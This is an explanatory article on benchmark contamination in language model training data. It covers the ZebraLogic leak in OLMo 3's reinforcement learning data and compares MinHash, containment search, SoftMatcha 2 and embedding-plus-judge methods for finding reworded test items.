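ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which a model has to work out, for example, who lives in which house from a list of clues. Ai2 reported a score on it for OLMo 3 Instruct. In a wider study of OLMo 3's training data, Spiesberger and colleagues then found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, including their solutions, in the model's reinforcement learning data. The share was at least 70% for puzzles with a grid of 4 by 4 or larger.

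Because Ai2 releases the data and reports the model's score after each stage of post-training, outsiders could also work out when the model trained on these puzzles. It scored 18% after training on worked examples, 28.4% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies of the puzzles in the answer pairs, so they attribute the increase from 18% to 28.4% to a general improvement in reasoning. They think the increase after reinforcement learning is likely due to training on the test puzzles.

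That explanation is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it. The model had just gained 10.4 points in a stage with no known leak, so reinforcement learning on other problems could also have added 4.5. The model also didn't learn to solve every leaked puzzle. Its score of 32.9% means it solved about 329 puzzles, but at least 495 were in the training data, so it failed at least 166 of those. A better test would compare its progress on leaked and unleaked puzzles of the same size before and after reinforcement learning. Outsiders can run this test because they know which puzzles leaked and can download the model from both stages.

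The OLMo team has since fixed the error, according to Spiesberger and colleagues. Open data can also help researchers avoid such problems before a test. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) aimed to test a model on unpublished texts it had never seen. The study used OLMo 2 because its training data was public, and searched all of that data for every sentence in the collection of unpublished texts.

### The incentive to keep data closed

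Ai2 had to correct an error that nobody could have found this way if Ai2 had kept its data private. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that readers may wrongly conclude that OLMo is unusually contaminated, which would give other developers a reason not to release their data. A company with a similar leak in a private dataset would probably face no such criticism and could keep reporting the inflated score.

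Outsiders can sometimes detect contamination even when a developer keeps its training data closed, because the model may reproduce test items. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, whereas neither *Infini-gram mini* nor Zhou and colleagues found more than 2% of it in the open corpora they searched. But a leak like ZebraLogic's might never be detected this way, because reinforcement learning rewarded the model for reaching the right solution, which it can do without being able to reproduce the puzzle.

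Open developers benefit from releasing their data, because outsiders find errors they missed and can check the corrections. This may not persuade a company whose sales depend on its benchmark scores to release its own data. Zhang and colleagues propose requiring every developer to report the overlap between its training data and its tests, which would make closed developers account for contamination too. Their figures would still be hard to verify without access to the data.

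## How are reworded copies of test items found?

An exact search misses a test item that someone has reworded, so auditors also use methods that tolerate differences. Methods that tolerate more rewording tend to cost more and to flag more unrelated text. Four altered versions of the baker problem show how far each method reaches:

| Version | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One word changed | A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sold 95 of them before noon. How many rolls are left? | 73 |
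| New numbers | A baker fills 16 trays with 10 rolls each and sells 85 of them before noon. How many rolls are left? | 75 |
| Reworded | A bakery puts a dozen rolls on each of 14 trays. By midday it has sold 95. What number remain? | 73 |
| German | Ein Bäcker füllt 14 Bleche mit je 12 Brötchen und verkauft 95 davon vor dem Mittag. Wie viele Brötchen bleiben übrig? | 73 |

### MinHash

MinHash estimates how many short runs of words two texts have in common. Developers mostly use it to remove near-identical documents from a corpus. The software first lists every run of, say, three consecutive words in each text. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct runs they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

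J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The baker problem has 19 three-word runs. Changing "sells" to "sold" replaces three of them, so the two versions share 16 of 22 distinct runs, a similarity of 73%.

Comparing the full lists for every pair of documents would take too long, so MinHash reduces each list to a short signature. The software applies a hash function to every run and keeps only the smallest number for each text. Each of the 22 runs is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the two texts agree if that run is one of the 16 they share. The chance that they agree is therefore 16/22, their Jaccard similarity. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a report on a Somali web corpus, repeats this with 64 hash functions. The share of the 64 numbers on which two texts agree estimates their similarity, with a standard error of at most about six percentage points.

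Billions of signatures are still too many to compare in pairs. The software therefore cuts each signature into bands, 16 bands of four numbers in this case, and groups texts that have an identical band. Only texts in the same group become candidates for a full comparison. If two texts have similarity s, one number agrees with probability s and a whole band of r numbers with probability s^r. The chance that at least one of b bands agrees is:

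chance of becoming a candidate = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 16 bands of four, the baker problem gives these results:

| Training text | Shared runs | Similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy on its own | 19 of 19 | 100% | 100% |
| One word changed | 16 of 22 | 73% | 99.5% |
| New numbers | 10 of 28 | 36% | 23% |
| Reworded | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| German | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Exact copy inside a 1,000-word page | 19 of 998 | 1.9% | 0.0002% |

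The version with "sold" almost always becomes a candidate, but *SomaliWeb v1* would then reject it, because it calculates the exact similarity and accepts only pairs at 80% or above. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic web pages, uses runs of five words and 14 bands of eight, and would probably not retrieve this version at all. With five-word runs, the "sold" version has a similarity of 55%, which gives it about a 10% chance of becoming a candidate. The chance is 92% at 80% similarity and 5% at 50%.

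The last row of the table shows a bigger problem for audits. The page contains the baker problem word for word, but the page's other 979 runs, which the problem doesn't share, lower the Jaccard similarity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents among the texts that MinHash can miss. Spiesberger and colleagues tried MinHash and a 13-gram check on reworded programming problems they had already confirmed in OLMo 3's data, and the two together caught less than 0.1%.

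Dividing the number of shared runs by the number of runs in the test item alone would solve the problem of long pages. This measure, called containment, is 100% for the exact copy inside the page. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, shows that containment can find overlap that MinHash misses. After removing near-duplicates with MinHash, the developers checked 2,944 sampled documents and found that about 6% still had at least half their content elsewhere in the training data.

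*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches directly for containment. It hashes every run of four words, keeps the smallest of every six consecutive hashes, and records where it occurred. Any shared passage of nine or more words therefore always produces at least one matching hash. The tool reports a match only if at least five matching hashes occur close together, in the same order and with nearly the same spacing. In tests on three collections, at least 98% of its matches were correct at a setting that found 99% of the shared passages.

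But those passages were about half a page long, and test items are often much shorter. The baker problem has only 18 four-word runs, and the tool would keep about four or five of their hashes. Even an exact copy might fall short of the minimum of five, so an auditor would have to lower that minimum. Olsen and colleagues also designed the tool to ignore paraphrases, because they built it mainly to find copyrighted text.

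### Inexact string search with SoftMatcha 2

SoftMatcha 2 can match text even when individual words differ. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it, so "gold" and "silver" have similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if the words are unrelated.

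To compare two phrases, the software combines the similarities c₁, c₂ and so on of their corresponding words:

similarity = 1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), where β = 10,000

The phrase similarity is close to the similarity of the worst-matching pair of words, minus a small deduction for other changes. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", for example, the word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85, and the phrase similarity is 0.62. An added or missing word also lowers the phrase similarity, but much less if it is a word such as "the" than if it is an informative one.

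A suffix array can look up only one string at a time, but a ten-word query may have millions of similar phrases. SoftMatcha 2 avoids looking up most of them by building the phrases one word at a time. For "baker fills 14 trays", it would start with words similar to "baker", perhaps including "chef", and extend each with words similar to "fills". If "chef loads" doesn't occur in the corpus, longer phrases that start with it can't occur either, so the software doesn't extend it. In one test by Yoneda and colleagues, about 75,000 phrases were similar enough to the first five words of a typical query, but only 49 of them occurred in the corpus. On the full 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, 95% of inexact searches took less than 0.28 seconds.

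Yoneda and colleagues used the tool to search FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 items from seven benchmarks. They flagged an item if at least 80% of its ten-token strings had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 items, and inexact matching flagged another 36. They read all 36 and judged 29 to be real matches, of which 18 were reworded and 11 had changed numbers.

This is a small gain, and most of the 18 reworded items had barely changed, often differing from the corpus text only by a comma or a small word such as "in" or "a". An exact search that ignored punctuation would have found several of them. At least one of the 18 matches is doubtful. It pairs an MMLU question about excavating human remains with a passage about a particular skeleton, and the two have little in common except the name of a law. The items with changed numbers can be more revealing. One algebra problem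 appears in the corpus with different numbers, followed directly by a worked solution.

In the version of the baker problem with "sold", every other word is the same, so the phrase similarity equals the similarity of "sells" and "sold". SoftMatcha 2 would flag this version if those two words score at least 0.6. It would probably also flag the version with new numbers, since numbers tend to have similar vectors. It would miss the reworded version because it compares phrases word by word. It can't match "12" with "a dozen" or "U.S." with "United States", and it can't handle a change in word order. It also can't match the German version using its English word vectors.

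### Embeddings and an LLM judge

An embedding represents a passage as a single vector. The model that produces it is trained to give passages with similar meanings similar vectors, even if their wording or order differs. An auditor embeds every test item and every passage of the corpus, then finds the k passages whose vectors are closest to each item's. The auditor then uses a second language model, the judge, to check whether each of these passages contains essentially the same problem as the test item.

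*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, the 2023 paper by Yang, Chiang and colleagues, proposed this combination under the name LLM Decontaminator. They first showed why exact matching was not enough. GPT-4 reworded test items until a search for shared n-grams no longer found them, and the team then trained models from Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama families on the results. They also translated MMLU into Chinese and HumanEval's Python solutions into C and four other programming languages. The scores below are percentages on the original tests:

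| Model and benchmark | Before | After training on reworded items | After training on translated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.3 | 88.5 | 91.1 (Chinese) |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8 | 89.9 | 93.7 (Chinese) |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 14.6 | 86.7 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | Not tested |
| CodeLlama 7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 67.7 | 45.7 (C), 59.8 (five languages) |
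| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (C), 67.1 (five languages) |

By comparison, GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval. For the MMLU scores in the table, the team reworded or translated only the questions and left the answer options unchanged. When the team changed the options too, the larger model scored 85.9 after training on the English version and 80.9 after training on the Chinese one, so part of the gain in the table probably came from recognising the options.

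These experiments show that a model can learn a test from reworded or translated copies, but the conditions were extreme. The Llama models were trained on the reworded MMLU questions 16 times, with no other text mixed in. A single paraphrase among trillions of tokens would have a much smaller effect, if any.

Yang and colleagues then compared several ways of finding the reworded items, using 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs for each test. They reported F1, which is high only if both precision (the share of flagged pairs that are contaminated) and recall (the share of contaminated pairs that are flagged) are high. Searching for shared 10-grams scored 0 on every reworded or translated set. An English embedding model with a similarity cut-off scored 0.985 on reworded algebra questions but 0.179 on Chinese translations of them. A multilingual model scored at least 0.939 on the Chinese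 questions but 0.111 on reworded questions about US history. GPT-4, used as a judge, scored at least 0.94 on every set.

### Why a similarity cut-off isn't enough

Flagging every pair above a fixed similarity would take less computation than using the judge, but Yang and colleagues found that no single cut-off worked, even within MMLU. A cut-off of 0.8 suited abstract algebra, where different questions look alike, but missed reworded questions in sociology. A cut-off of 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

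Xin also measured this trade-off for training problems in mathematics. The figures below are for the three collections set aside for testing. Each cut-off rule also flags pairs with closely matching wording, and recall covers only pairs that at least one search method had retrieved:

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 0.80 or more | 16% | 99% |
| Similarity of 0.85 or more | 28% | 97% |
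| Similarity of 0.90 or more | 67% | 88% |
| Similarity of 0.95 or more | 82% | 63% |
| Similarity of 0.98 or more | 70% | 30% |
| Mainly an LLM judge's verdicts | 98% | 98% |

No cut-off reached 90% on both measures. The results also varied between collections, and precision never rose above 22% on the ones Xin used to choose a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.80 would remove 16,067 training problems across all 16 collections, about 12 times as many as the rule with the judge. Reviewers checked 59 problems that the 0.80 cut-off would remove and found that 52 were simply different problems.

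Many of the errors come from problems like the baker problem with new numbers. The altered problem's embedding would probably be very close to the original's, but Xin doesn't count a problem as contaminated if the numbers and the answer have changed. Yoneda and colleagues do count such problems, which make up 11 of their 29 finds. A judge also needs a rule for these problems, and its results depend on that rule as well as on how accurately it interprets the problems.

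LLM Decontaminator did poorly in one test, probably in large part because of how the test defined contamination. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested it in *TRACER* on 540 pairs of programming tasks, with GPT-5 as the judge. Every pair it flagged was contaminated, but its recall was only 17%, compared with 91% for their own method. They counted 265 pairs as contaminated, including 128 in which the tasks had different goals but used the same underlying method. Only 29 pairs were functionally identical. At 17% recall, LLM Decontaminator flagged about 45 pairs, so it could have found all 29 and still received this score.

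### How many passages to check

The other main choice is k, the number of passages the judge reads for each test item. Checking more passages can find duplicates that the embedding ranked lower. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched OLMo 3's data for competition programming problems, the closest passage was a duplicate for 28% of the problems, but 76% had a duplicate among the 100 closest passages from each dataset. With five datasets and 468 problems, k = 100 per dataset means up to 234,000 verdicts.

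Di and colleagues paid about one cent per GPT-5 verdict, so a search of that size would cost roughly $2,200. To reduce the number of verdicts, their own method treats pairs with a similarity of 0.6 or below as unrelated and those at 0.9 or above as duplicates, and sends only the rest to the judge. This cut the number of pairs to judge from 171,654 to 13,489 and the cost from $1,636 to $129, with no loss of accuracy. Rewriting all the tasks in a standard format beforehand mattered much more for accuracy, as F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.72 without that step.

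### What the 2023 search found

Yang and colleagues used LLM Decontaminator to search several datasets for HumanEval problems. They searched small samples of three pretraining collections. The sample from The Stack contained reworded versions of 18.9% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 15.9% for StarCoder's training data and 8.5% for RedPajama. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 12.8%, so a dataset can contain reworded test items even if nobody deliberately copied them there.

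These rates are much higher than the 1.8% of HumanEval that Zhou and colleagues found in StarCoder's data. The samples covered only a few gigabytes each, so the full collections could contain more. But the rates depend on GPT-4's judgments, and some HumanEval problems are so basic that similar exercises are bound to exist. One match in CodeAlpaca, for example, asks for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. Di and colleagues exclude such tasks, which made up about 19% of the pairs their judge flagged.

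Other matches are harder to dismiss. The MATH benchmark's test set includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and its training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" Yang and colleagues found 79 such cases among the 5,000 test problems. They found 769 in MathInstruct, a larger collection that draws on MATH.

### The cost of embedding a corpus

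A model has to embed the corpus before the judge can read anything, and for a pretraining corpus this is by far the most expensive step. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of text, nearly all of it a 1% sample of OLMo 3's pretraining data. This took about two days on eight H100s, which are Nvidia processors built for AI. The full pretraining data would take roughly 200 days on the same eight processors and cost about $77,000, assuming a price of $2 an hour for each processor. An auditor could reuse the embeddings for every later benchmark, but would have to embed the corpus again to use a better embedding model.

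A large company could easily afford this, but most outside auditors couldn't. Spiesberger and colleagues say they sampled the pretraining data because their budget was limited. A passage that occurs only once has a 1% chance of being in a 1% sample.

Developers face the same constraints and often use embeddings only on the smaller post-training datasets. The embedding search in *IronLLM*, for example, covered only the instruction data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports using embeddings and a judge to compare post-training data with 30 benchmarks. The developers removed 20,671 training examples, about 0.09% of the total, that matched questions from 22 of the benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* checks all the training data but uses only n-grams, which it acknowledges won't find paraphrased or translated items.

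A smaller embedding model would reduce the computation needed for a full search. Spiesberger and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Xin used one with 0.6 billion. If computation falls in proportion to model size, the smaller model could embed OLMo 3's pretraining data in about 120 GPU-days. But it might rank some reworded items too low to reach the judge.

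Long passages cause a similar problem for any embedding model, because a single vector must represent everything in the passage. Olsen and colleagues tested an embedding search that used one vector per document. It almost always scored documents that shared a passage of about half a page lower than paraphrased or rearranged documents. Splitting pages into short pieces would help, but would produce more vectors to store and compare.

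FindMyText doesn't need GPUs. At the speed Olsen and colleagues report, one machine with 128 processors could compute the hashes for OLMo 3's pretraining data in about eight hours, though building the index would take more time. But FindMyText would find only nearly exact copies. To search for paraphrases and translations with less computation, an auditor could embed only the relevant part of the corpus. Ai2 has already sorted OLMo 3's web pages by topic, so a search for GSM8K could start with the mathematics pages, though it would miss a copy of the baker problem on a page about baking.

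## What did a search by meaning find in the data of OLMo 3?

Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate in OLMo 3's training data for every MBPP problem they checked, and for about 76% of a set of harder Codeforces problems. *Infini-gram mini* and a study by Zhou and colleagues had found less than 2% of MBPP in any corpus they searched. The gap comes partly from the search method and partly from a broad definition of a duplicate, which covers many texts that teach a solution without repeating the problem.

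### How the search worked

Besides the 1% sample of pretraining and mid-training data, the search covered all the data used to post-train OLMo 3 Instruct. Gemini 3 Flash judged the passages closest to 257 MBPP problems and the 468 Codeforces problems, up to 100 per dataset. A pair counted as a duplicate if the two problems were the same, or if the training problem was more general, so that solving it would also solve the test item. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), an intermediate draft of the paper, adds that Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that the first judge had flagged, and that the team labelled 190 pairs by hand. The table shows how often the judge called a pair a duplicate, according to its hand-assigned type:

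| Type of pair, as labelled by hand | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, nearly the same wording | 100% | 100% (one pair) |
| Same problem in other words | 100% | 96.5% |
| Training problem is more general | 70% | 83.5% |
| Training problem covers only part of the test item | 4% | 5.5% |
| Shared technique only | 0% | Not used |
| Unrelated | 0% | 4.5% |

The first three types are real duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are probably too low, because the judge missed some of these and wrongly accepted few other pairs. However, duplicates are so rare that even a low rate of false positives could inflate the figures. They confirmed 1,150 Codeforces pairs, about 0.5% of the 234,000 that the judge could have read. If the judge wrongly accepted one unrelated pair in 200, false positives alone could produce that many. The hand check included only 23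 Codeforces pairs of each type, too few to rule out such an error rate. Many of the matches are still likely to be real, because the second judge probably removed some mistakes and duplicates were much more common among the most similar pairs, but the possible false positives make the 76% less certain than it looks.

The MBPP result is more certain because the closest passage alone was a duplicate for 90% of the problems, compared with 28% for Codeforces. A search of the full pretraining data would probably find duplicates of more Codeforces problems. Easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

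The search found no duplicates of the murder mysteries in MuSR, a benchmark of long stories that require several steps of reasoning. In each mystery, the model has to decide which of two suspects is guilty. The closest passages had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none resembled a MuSR story when the researchers read them.

### What the duplicates look like

A language model sorted all 1,150 confirmed Codeforces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs by form. It had to treat every pair as a duplicate, so this step could not remove mistakes.

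| Form of duplicate | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same task in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite question with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem solved by the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

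Only the first four forms pose the same task as the test item. They make up 27% of the Codeforces pairs, or about 312. So at most two-thirds of the 468 problems can have a confirmed duplicate of this kind. The true share is probably well below that, because some problems have several.

Some matches are clearly contamination. In one Codeforces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and OLMo 3's instruction data contains a shortened version of the problem with the same rules and limits. But the solution given with it is wrong, because the code has Bob choose the moves that help Alice.

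Other matches look more like ordinary programming lessons. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The instruction data and the mid-training data both contain such functions. Another MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match finds the largest sum of any stretch of a list, using a textbook method called Kadane's algorithm. A programmer who knows that method can solve the MBPP problem by counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1.

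### Why developers' filters leave them in

Spiesberger and colleagues tried published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs, and none removed more than 6.5% of them. Ai2's filter for OLMo 3 first checks for a shared run of 13 tokens and examines a text further only if it finds one.

Other developers describe similar filters. In the documentation for nine model releases from seven developers, every named decontamination method compares strings. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 also mentions comparing meaning but gives no details.

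Newer projects sometimes do more, especially when they have little data to check. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compares only 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, using string matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning.

A small model trained to recognise duplicates could make larger checks practical. Spiesberger and colleagues trained one on the judge's Codeforces verdicts. It found 84% of the duplicates in a held-out set and wrongly flagged three of the 384 other pairs (0.8%). At those rates, if 0.5% of the pairs in a real search are duplicates, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. A developer might accept this, since deleting some harmless exercises does little damage, but an auditor would still have to check each flag.

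### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OLMo 3 7B Instruct on duplicates of half the items in each benchmark, then tested it on both halves. In the table, "seen" items are those whose duplicates were in the fine-tuning data.

The semantic duplicates were artificial. For MuSR, a language model wrote new stories from the same underlying plots, sometimes with changes to clues that don't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, the team reworded the puzzles, reordered their clues or replaced categories such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 paraphrased the tasks and wrote new Python solutions. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned the model on the most similar passages from OLMo 3's own data. The scores are percentages, and ranges cover several versions of the training data.

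| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 (True Detective) |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Similar passages | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 (ARC-Challenge) |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
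| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| | Similar passages | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 (HumanEval) |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar passages | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, OLMo 3 gained about 20 points on both halves. It can't have memorised answers to the unseen half, so it must have learned something about solving mysteries of this kind. It may have learned this largely from the worked reasoning that another model wrote for the training examples. OLMo 3 reached about 86% to 87% with reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR, and 81% to 83% with reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%.

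Semantic duplicates did little to raise the ZebraLogic score, and the version that combined all three kinds of change lowered it by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the altered puzzles and their worked solutions had become too different from the test. The results are also hard to interpret because OLMo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the benchmark, so many of the "unseen" puzzles weren't new to it.

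On MBPP, exact duplicates helped mainly with the seen items, while semantic duplicates helped modestly with both halves. The 7.2-point gain on the unseen half could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to other items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The related benchmarks they use are too weak to show that a gain is shallow, as they partly acknowledge. OLMo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, a set of detective puzzles, so it could have become somewhat better at solving mysteries without its score changing. ARC-Challenge tests school science, so it is a poor check for progress on logic grids. HumanEval is much more similar to MBPP, and the model's score on it rose by 11.7 points after training on MBPP's semantic duplicates, more than its score on either half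 of MBPP. Training on those duplicates seems to have made the model better at writing short Python programs in general.

### Training at an estimated natural rate

The fine-tuning data in these experiments consisted entirely of duplicates, whereas duplicates in real training data are mixed with much other text. To estimate a realistic rate, Spiesberger and colleagues took the 0.1% of passages most similar to each MBPP problem and found that about 40% of them were duplicates. That gives 0.001 × 0.4, or about four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples.

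They applied this rate to MuSR, which has no natural duplicates in OLMo 3's data. Starting with 10,000 ordinary instruction examples, they replaced 500 with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. They trained three base models on this mixture, on the original clean data, and on a version with exact copies instead. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 items after five and ten passes through the data:

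| Model | Before | Clean, 5 passes | Semantic duplicates, 5 passes | Clean, 10 passes | Semantic duplicates, 10 passes | Exact copies, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.8 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 56.4 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

After ten passes, all three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on these unseen items if their training data had included semantic duplicates of the other half, a statistically significant difference for each model. But in OLMo 3 the effect was absent after five passes, and about half of the later gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. The intermediate draft concluded from OLMo 3's results that training on semantic duplicates improves scores on unseen items more than training on exact ones. The latest version notes that this difference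 isn't significant, and the Qwen models show no significant difference between the two kinds of duplicates after ten passes either.

Four per 10,000 may not be a natural rate. It comes from a benchmark of very basic programming tasks, for which duplicates are unusually common. An appendix to the paper mentions only "tens to one hundred" duplicates per MBPP problem among roughly 350 million texts, a rate more than a thousand times lower. That count probably includes only the duplicates found among the few hundred passages the judge read for each problem, so the true rate could lie anywhere between the two. Codeforces problems had only a few duplicates each. The number of passes also matters, because after ten passes a model has read duplicates of each seen item 40 times.

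None of the 500 added stories duplicates an item in the unseen half, so the gains there also aren't an effect of duplication. For those items, the stories are practice. The difference between the gains on the two halves is a better estimate of what duplication adds. On the seen half, the models gained 16.9, 13.2 and 15.3 points over those trained on clean data, which is 5.5, 3.3 and 3.9 points more than on the unseen half. Most of the improvement on the seen half therefore came from practice with murder mysteries rather than from having seen those particular plots.

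### Does learning the subject count as contamination?

Spiesberger and colleagues define a duplicate by its function, regardless of wording or origin. Their final instruction to the judge was to accept a pair if the training problem supplied significant insight needed to solve a major part of the test problem. They note that many duplicates may have arisen independently of the benchmark.

The obvious objection is that education works the same way. Anyone who learns Python learns to flatten a nested list, and a corpus with no page about it would be strange. If every such page counts as contamination, a model can pass MBPP cleanly only by working out basic programming for itself. The problem is worse for tests of knowledge. *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, Leech's funding proposal for the study, gives "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" as a semantic duplicate of a request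 to name the artist behind La Gioconda, another name for the same painting. A model has to learn this fact from its training data, and a general knowledge test is supposed to measure whether it did.

One of Spiesberger and colleagues' two partial answers is the comparison with similar passages. If exposure to the subject were enough to raise scores, training on those passages should have helped, and it hardly did. But the closest passages to MuSR weren't mysteries of the same kind, so they gave the model no practice at the task. A fairer comparison would use new mysteries with different plots and the same sort of worked reasoning. The results on the unseen half, where scores rose, come close to that comparison.

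Their other answer is that if developers try to cover every common task in training, people should stop reading the model's benchmark scores as evidence of performance on unfamiliar problems. They accept that developers may reasonably train this way, and that such a model could be useful even if it generalises poorly. This point is sound whether or not a lesson on nested lists counts as a duplicate. The functional definition is useful for asking how far a test is from the training data, but it's a poor basis for saying that a benchmark has leaked. The figure of 100% for MBPP is easy to misread as evidence of a leak.

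### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) offer a better name for much of what the MuSR experiments show, "training on the test task". This means using knowledge of a benchmark to prepare a model, whether or not the training data includes any of the benchmark's items. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to pretraining, or compare selections of web pages and choose the one that gives the best benchmark scores. They treat this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it can distort comparisons between models.

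Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models and split them into those trained before and after November 2023. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

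Memorised test items could in principle explain the newer models' lead, so a further test compared the models on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in two formats. In the usual format, a model picks the answer to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation, and the newer models had no advantage. When the questions listed lettered options, as MMLU does, the newer models were well ahead. The questions and answers were the same in both formats, so the lead probably came from practice with multiple-choice tests.

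A search for test items can't detect this kind of preparation, even in a fully open corpus. DCLM-baseline, for example, owes part of its quality to a filter that favours web pages resembling a popular set of instruction data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that such a filter may raise scores by selecting more practice material. An auditor could read every selected page and find no benchmark questions.

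Their remedy is to give all models the same practice before comparing them. They liken this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes adopted it. The remedy needs enough suitable practice data and extra computation, and it works only for models that outsiders can fine-tune. It also can't show how well a model would do on a task it hadn't been prepared for, which is what Spiesberger and colleagues want to know.

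### An earlier search for solutions to programming problems

When every item in a benchmark has a duplicate, an auditor has no clean items left for comparison. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, used a narrower definition that avoids this problem. They searched the GitHub portion of the Pile and 60 gigabytes of Python files from The Stack for the reference solutions to 500 MBPP problems and 164 HumanEval problems.

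They first compared each solution with every stretch of code of the same length, counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. They then ran the 500 closest matches through Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs and ignores variable names. A solution counted as seen if either method gave a perfect score. By this rule, the Pile contained solutions to 3.6% of MBPP problems and 12.2% of HumanEval problems. The Stack contained solutions to 20.8% of MBPP and 18.9% of HumanEval, even though its developers had removed exact matches to both benchmarks.

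The measured contamination of MBPP therefore depends heavily on what counts as a match:

| Search | Corpus | What counts as a match | Share of MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Infini-gram mini* | DCLM-baseline | At least 80% of the question's 50-character strings | 0.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | StarCoder's training data | Near-duplicates confirmed by people | 0.4% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Stack (Python) | Solution with the same text or structure | 20.8% |
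| Spiesberger and colleagues | OLMo 3's data | Text that supplies the means of solving the problem | 100% |

The searches used different corpora and sets of problems, but the second and third covered closely related collections of code. Structural matching probably explains much of the gap between those two searches' results, because short programs with different purposes can have the same structure. Riddell and colleagues report one perfect match in which the MBPP solution counts the positive numbers in a list, while the program from The Stack counts the values that are zero or below.

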